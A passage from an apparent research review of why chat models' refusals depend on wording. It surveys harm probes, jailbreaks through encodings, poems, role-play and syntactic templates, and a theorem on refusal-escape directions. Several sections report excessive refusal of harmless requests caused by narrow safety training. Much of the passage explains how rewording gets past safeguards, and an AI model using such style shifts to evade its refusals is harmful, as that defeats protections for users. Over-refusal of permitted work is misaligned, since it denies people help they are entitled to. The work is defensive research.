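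The most recent results are in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, by Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at the company Reflection AI. They trained a probe on over a million labelled passages from long sessions with AI agents. They set its cut-offs to flag at most 5 per cent of harmless sessions in a validation set, then kept them fixed. On similar sessions, the probe caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages. On isolated requests from another benchmark, it caught 78.7 per cent, although its AUROC there was 0.962. It flagged 5.7 per cent of that benchmark's harmless requests but only 0.6 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. The same cut-off can therefore be too strict for some inputs and too lenient for others, as in the invented example.

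Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had got past the model's safeguards. The probe cut the estimated rate of successful, unflagged attacks from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent. But for 16 of the 88 harmful goals, at least one successful attack still went unflagged, even though the attackers had received no feedback from the probe that might have helped them avoid it.

These probes work well partly because their training data includes many kinds of attack. For example, the data for Alfano and colleagues' probe included persuasion and automatically rewritten prompts. This is sensible for a safeguard, but it makes the probe less informative about the model. With a million labelled passages, about 350,000 adjustable parameters and a running memory of the conversation, the probe might learn to recognise harm even if the model does not. If a simple probe trained only on plain requests also worked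 on poems, that would be better evidence that the model represents harm in both.

### Information the model doesn't use

A model has to represent what a request is about to answer it, so anyone with access to its activations may be able to work out that the request is harmful, much as they could from the text. This doesn't show that the model has judged the request harmful, or that its behaviour depends on such a judgement.

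*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) shows, for truthfulness, that what a probe detects can differ from what affects a model's answer. The study took a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma 2 9B and broke its direction down into sparse-autoencoder features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched the probe's direction, and again by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12 per cent.

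The team then ablated different sets of features, counting only cases where the model's output stayed coherent. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists changed up to 27 per cent of the answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random ones changed 1 per cent. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe mainly changed the probe's reading. Harm probes might behave differently, but a probe's accuracy isn't enough to show that the model relies on the same information.

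With plain requests, researchers can lower the harm component and see whether the model stops refusing, using an equal change along a random direction as a control. If the model already answers a reworded request, there is no refusal to remove, so researchers would have to look for an effect on some other behaviour.

Researchers could, for example, test whether the model uses the harm component to judge harm. They would ask the neutral-letter question already suggested for role-play about the reworded request, then remove the harm component at the end of the request and ask again. They would do the same for a harmless request in the same style. If the answer for the harmful request changes from yes to no, and removing a random direction has no such effect, the model was using the component to judge harm even though it hadn't refused. If the answer stays the same, the judgement may depend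 on a different signal, and a high probe score on that request would not support the disconnection account.

No one has yet run such a test on the harm probe that Klerings and colleagues used across eight grammatical forms. They did steer a grammatical feature, but it came from a separate search.

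## Why would safety training tie refusal to wording?

Chat models can refuse a harmful request in one wording and comply with it in another that they also understand, so their refusals don't depend on harmfulness alone. The obvious place to look for the reason is the training that taught them to refuse.

### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two explanations that later studies still use, one of which is mismatched generalisation. General training covers far more languages, formats and encodings than safety training does, so a model can learn to follow a kind of request that it never learned to refuse. In their best example, the request and the answer were both in a common text encoding. GPT-4 answered 34 per cent of 32 harmful requests in this form. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent, mostly because it couldn't read them.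 Since the more capable model was less safe here, Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the problem.

Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to refuse harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, a user can add harmless-looking rules about the form of the reply that are hard to obey while refusing. With such rules, GPT-4 answered 25 per cent of the harmful requests. With the opposite rules it answered none, so the effect came from what the rules demanded and not from the extra text. Making the model bigger doesn't remove this conflict either, because it comes from what developers train the model to do.

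Wei and colleagues couldn't examine the internals of the closed models they tested, but their explanations predict different internal patterns. Under mismatched generalisation, there should be a disconnection between the harm and refusal signals if the model's representation of harm extends to the new wording, and both signals should be weak if it doesn't. Under competing objectives, both signals could be strong and the model could still answer because something else outweighs them. *JailbreakScope* found a fully active refusal head for machine-rewritten requests in Llama-2 7B, which fits this pattern. However, the predictions overlap, because a competing instruction might also weaken the refusal signal before the layer where researchers measure it.

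### When a model learns harm and when it learns refusal

Mismatched generalisation can separate refusal from the recognition of harm only if a model learns to recognise harm during pretraining and learns to refuse later, from a narrower set of examples. There is some evidence from base models that recognition comes first. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a neuron linked to refusal in chat models already largely separates harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training. But the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which also differ in wording, so the neuron may be responding partly to wording.

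Olmo 3 7B has public checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Researchers computed harmfulness directions for seven categories of harm at 39 of these checkpoints, from the untrained network to the finished chat model. Even the untrained network separated harmful from harmless test prompts with a very high AUROC. Its weights were random, so it can't have represented harm, and the separation came from the different words in the two sets of prompts.

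Rewriting the test prompts in new vocabulary lowered the early scores in some categories to between 0.6 and 0.8, which is still too high for an untrained network. The result became believable only with the matched prompts from *False Sense of Security*, which replace harmful content with harmless content but keep the sentence structure. On these, the untrained network scored near chance, and the score then rose fairly steadily through training. This is decent evidence that models learn to distinguish harm during pretraining, and it is stronger than the high scores of base models on unmatched prompts.

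The evidence that refusal comes later is less direct. The researchers took directions from six checkpoints and added each to the finished chat model. Directions from the earliest checkpoints mostly made its output incoherent. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards had modest but predictable effects on refusal, and those from after chat training began had much larger effects. The direction also changed most between the base model and the first stage of chat training.

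That timing fits the idea that chat training attaches refusal to an existing representation of harm, but it also fits two less interesting explanations. Chat training may have rotated the harm representation, so that a direction from an older checkpoint would work poorly in the finished model even if that checkpoint represented harm well. Also, harmful prompts and refused prompts mostly overlap in a chat model, so a harm direction computed there probably includes some refusal already. Steering each checkpoint along its own harm direction would be more informative, because it would show when refusals first appear.

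The Olmo study also didn't compare commands with poems or role-play, so a model's representation of harm may already be weaker in some styles before chat training.

### How one cue can cause two kinds of mistake

If refusal training uses narrow examples, it may attach refusal to anything those examples share. A small invented example shows how this could make a model refuse too much and too little at the same time. Give each request a harm value $h$ and a value $w$ for familiar wording, and let the model refuse when a weighted sum of the two is high enough. In training, every refused request has both cues and every answered request has neither. Nothing in the data separates the cues, so training that starts with both weights at zero and treats them alike ends with

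$$\text{refusal score} = 0.5h + 0.5w$$

If the training data also includes harmless requests in the familiar wording, paired with answers, the only exact fit puts all the weight on harm, because these requests have $h = 0$ and $w = 1$ and must score zero.

| Request | $h$ | $w$ | Original score | Score after adding matched harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar wording | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
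| Harmless, familiar wording | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Harmful, new wording | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Mildly harmful, familiar wording | 0.4 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

Originally, the harmless request in familiar wording has the same score as the harmful one in new wording, so no threshold would let the model answer the first and refuse the second. The matched examples fix both mistakes, but they also lower the score of the mildly harmful request, which its wording had raised.

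In the experiment by Klerings and colleagues, Gemma-2 2B made both mistakes in roughly this pattern. It refused 98 to 100 per cent of harmful commands and statements, but also 25 to 30 per cent of harmless ones. For the other six grammatical forms, it refused only 76 to 90 per cent of harmful requests and 8 to 17 per cent of harmless ones.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied the excessive refusals in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful requests from a safety training set and had GPT-4o remove the harm while keeping everything else. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for instance, contains the harmless idea of making a video. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 8B that hardly refused anything. Before this training, the model refused 4 per cent of what remained of the requests once the harm was removed. After training on refusals alone, it refused all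 of them. It still refused 71 per cent when harmless examples were given 80 per cent of the weight in training.

Xue and colleagues' test suggests that subject matter affects refusal more than wording does, although they describe the leftovers as linguistic cues. When they reworded the leftovers but kept every event and object, the refusal rate barely moved, from 71 to 70.6 per cent. It fell to 64 per cent when the rewording could drop one element and to 45 per cent when it could drop several. The experiment supports the general idea that refusal spreads to whatever accompanies harm in training, but it doesn't show that refusal spreads to style.

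Their remedy resembles the matched examples in the table. They compared training on about 22,000 ordinary harmless instructions from Alpaca with training on 248 harmless requests built from the leftovers. With the smaller set, the Llama model's refusals of ordinary chat prompts fell from 57 to 21 per cent, while harmful answers on one benchmark rose from 1.4 to 8 per cent. This matches the trade-off predicted by the invented example, though the scoring only searched for stock refusal phrases.

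The model trained with Alpaca also refused 96 per cent of school maths problems, which doesn't fit this explanation because they have very little in common with harmful requests. The model seems instead to have learned to refuse nearly everything, and some of the improvement may come from avoiding that. Xue and colleagues didn't test harmful requests in new styles, so it's unknown whether matched harmless examples would also reduce missed refusals, as they do in the table.

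### Styles that come with answers

Ordinary training could also tie compliance to style. If a style appears thousands of times with helpful answers, a model may learn to answer any request written in that style, even a harmful one.

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful queries from seven test sets. They gave each model both the full query and its topic alone, without style wording such as "create a list of". In 32 of the models, the full queries had a higher attack success rate. But removing the style wording often removes the request too. For example, "create a list of healthy snacks" becomes "healthy snacks", which doesn't ask for anything in particular. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of style.

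Their fine-tuning experiments are more convincing. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on 1,000 harmless instructions that either all asked for a list or all asked for a poem. The model then gave more harmful answers in general, with the largest increase when the test requests asked for the same format as the training data. The poem requests asked for a poem but were not themselves written in verse. Mixing in instructions without the style wording reduced the effect.

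The team then trained on 10,000 instructions in each of six styles and tried adding safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals. The table gives the percentage-point change in attack success against Llama-3.1 8B on harmful requests in the same style as the training data.

| Training style | No safety examples | Safety examples in ordinary styles | 50 safety examples in the same style |
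|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

Ordinary safety examples worked almost as well as matching ones for lists, but for poems they removed only a little over half of the increase in harmful answers. Fifty examples in the matching style removed all of it. A model can therefore carry refusal over to a new style only in part and then learn the rest from very little data. We would expect this if the model already represents the harm, but Xiao and colleagues didn't measure that representation, so its presence is an inference.

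A related claim is that sentence structure can override meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of word classes (such as adverb, verb, noun) that recur in training data. They fine-tuned three OLMo 2 models on simple facts, always using the same template for a given type of fact. The models completed 92 to 94 per cent of the facts correctly in the usual template, and 90 to 93 per cent when antonyms reversed the meaning of the sentence. When the same facts appeared in a template from another subject, accuracy fell to between 40 and 51 per cent. The models had learned to use the template as a cue, but it wasn't enough alone, because accuracy was only 13 to 24 per cent when random words filled the usual template.

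Shaib and colleagues then tested refusal in OLMo-2 7B. They added a familiar instruction from a reasoning dataset, which contained no refusals, before each of 1,000 harmful requests, and the refusal rate fell from 40 to 2.5 per cent. They attribute this to syntax, but when they replaced the instruction's words with synonyms of the same word class, which kept the syntax the same, the refusal rate was 35.7 per cent. Nearly all of the effect therefore depended on the exact words. The instruction also gave the model an additional task, which could compete with refusing.

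Instructions from a maths dataset mostly had the opposite effect. Eight of the ten versions raised the refusal rate, in one case to 78.5 per cent. So phrases from harmless training data don't always make a model more willing to answer.

Still, these studies help to explain an apparent conflict. Klerings and colleagues link the large share of commands in training data to more refusals of harmful commands, while Xiao and colleagues link familiar instruction wording to fewer refusals. How often a form appears can't explain both results, but how the model learned to respond to harmful requests in that form could. The model may be more likely to refuse requests in a form that often accompanied refusals in training, and more likely to answer those in a form that nearly always accompanied help.

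### A claim that some dependence is unavoidable

In the explanations so far, refusal depends on wording because of a fault in the training data. Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) argue in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* that removing this dependence completely may conflict with keeping the model useful, whatever data it is trained on.

They treat a prompt as a point in the space of its token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer, and imagine moving that point by tiny amounts. Let $g$ be the direction in which the model's tendency to answer grows fastest. In the simplest case, a single unit direction $\hat{u}$ changes how harmful the model takes the prompt to be. Removing that part from $g$ leaves

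$$R = g - (\hat{u}^{\top} g)\,\hat{u}$$

which Chen and colleagues call a refusal-escape direction. A small step along $R$ makes the model more willing to answer without changing its reading of the harm. If $g = (3, 4)$ and $\hat{u} = (1, 0)$, then $R = (0, 4)$. $R$ is zero only when $g$ lies entirely along $\hat{u}$, meaning that at that point nothing but harm affects the choice between answering and refusing. This is a neat mathematical version of the disconnection account.

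The theorem is about making $R$ exactly zero for every prompt in some harmful region. It assumes that the functions involved are real-analytic, meaning a power series describes them near every point. If two such functions agree on any open region, however small, they must agree everywhere on the connected region around it. So if the attention and MLP layers have to compute one particular function to cancel $R$ for harmful prompts, they must compute the same function for nearby harmless prompts. If good answers to the harmless prompts need a different function, the model can't give those answers and also cancel $R$ exactly throughout the harmful region.

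Much of the argument depends on that final "if", which Chen and colleagues acknowledge they haven't proved for real models. They also acknowledge that a defence may not need exact cancellation, which matters because analytic functions can come as close to zero as anyone needs. The function $1/(1+e^{-50x})$ is never exactly zero, but at $x = -1$ it is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, and at $x = 1$ it is almost exactly 1. A model whose refusals depended on wording that weakly would be safe in practice.

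Real rewordings also change a request by more than a tiny step. Turning a command into a question replaces whole tokens, and the points between the two versions don't correspond to any text. To study these larger changes, Chen and colleagues drew a straight line between the embeddings of a refused request and a successful jailbreak, with blank placeholders where the jailbreak adds tokens. Across five types of attack on five models, they found that refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the shift towards answering.

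The way they chose $\hat{u}$ makes that result likely in advance. They took the direction that most affected the model's behaviour on the original request and assumed it was the harm direction, without measuring what the model treats as harmful. Because $\hat{u}$ has no component at the placeholder positions, anything an attack does by adding tokens automatically counts as preserving the harm. The paper leaves comparisons with failed attacks and harmless rewordings to future work. The argument gives a reason to expect some small dependence on things other than harm in any model of this kind. It doesn't explain why a conditional should work so much better than a command, or how much the difference could shrink with better training.

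### Does broader training data help?

One early example suggests that training on a new style can replace one cue for refusal with another. In tests by Wei and colleagues, Claude v1.3 refused nearly every harmful request in a role-play framing, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. It also refused a harmless request in the same framing. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one other attack still worked. The role-play framing itself seems to have become a reason to refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have learned something similar when training on past-tense refusals made it refuse more borderline harmless requests.

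The more recent evidence is better. In the retraining experiment by Klerings and colleagues, safety examples in mixed grammatical forms shrank the gap between the safest and least safe forms from 85 percentage points to 16. If training had only swapped one cue for another, the gap should have stayed large. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, models trained on style-matched safety examples answered harmless requests in those styles about as well as models trained on ordinary safety examples. A model that had learned to refuse the style itself would have done much worse. But that test used everyday instructions, so it could have missed new refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

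Broader training data therefore seems to make refusal depend less on a request's form, and it probably works better when it includes both harmless and harmful requests in each new style. If a style appears only with refusals or only with answers, the model can learn to refuse or answer based on the style.

Coverage is still a problem, because nobody can list every style in advance. *HARC*'s repair, which didn't train on code attacks, helped least against them. Xiao and colleagues report that their safety examples protected models even in styles absent from the training data, but without internal measurements, they couldn't show why. A stronger test would be to train a model on harmful and harmless requests in several styles, leave out one very different style, and check whether the refusal signal in that style now follows the harm signal. If it did, the model would have learned something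 more general than a longer list of styles to refuse.
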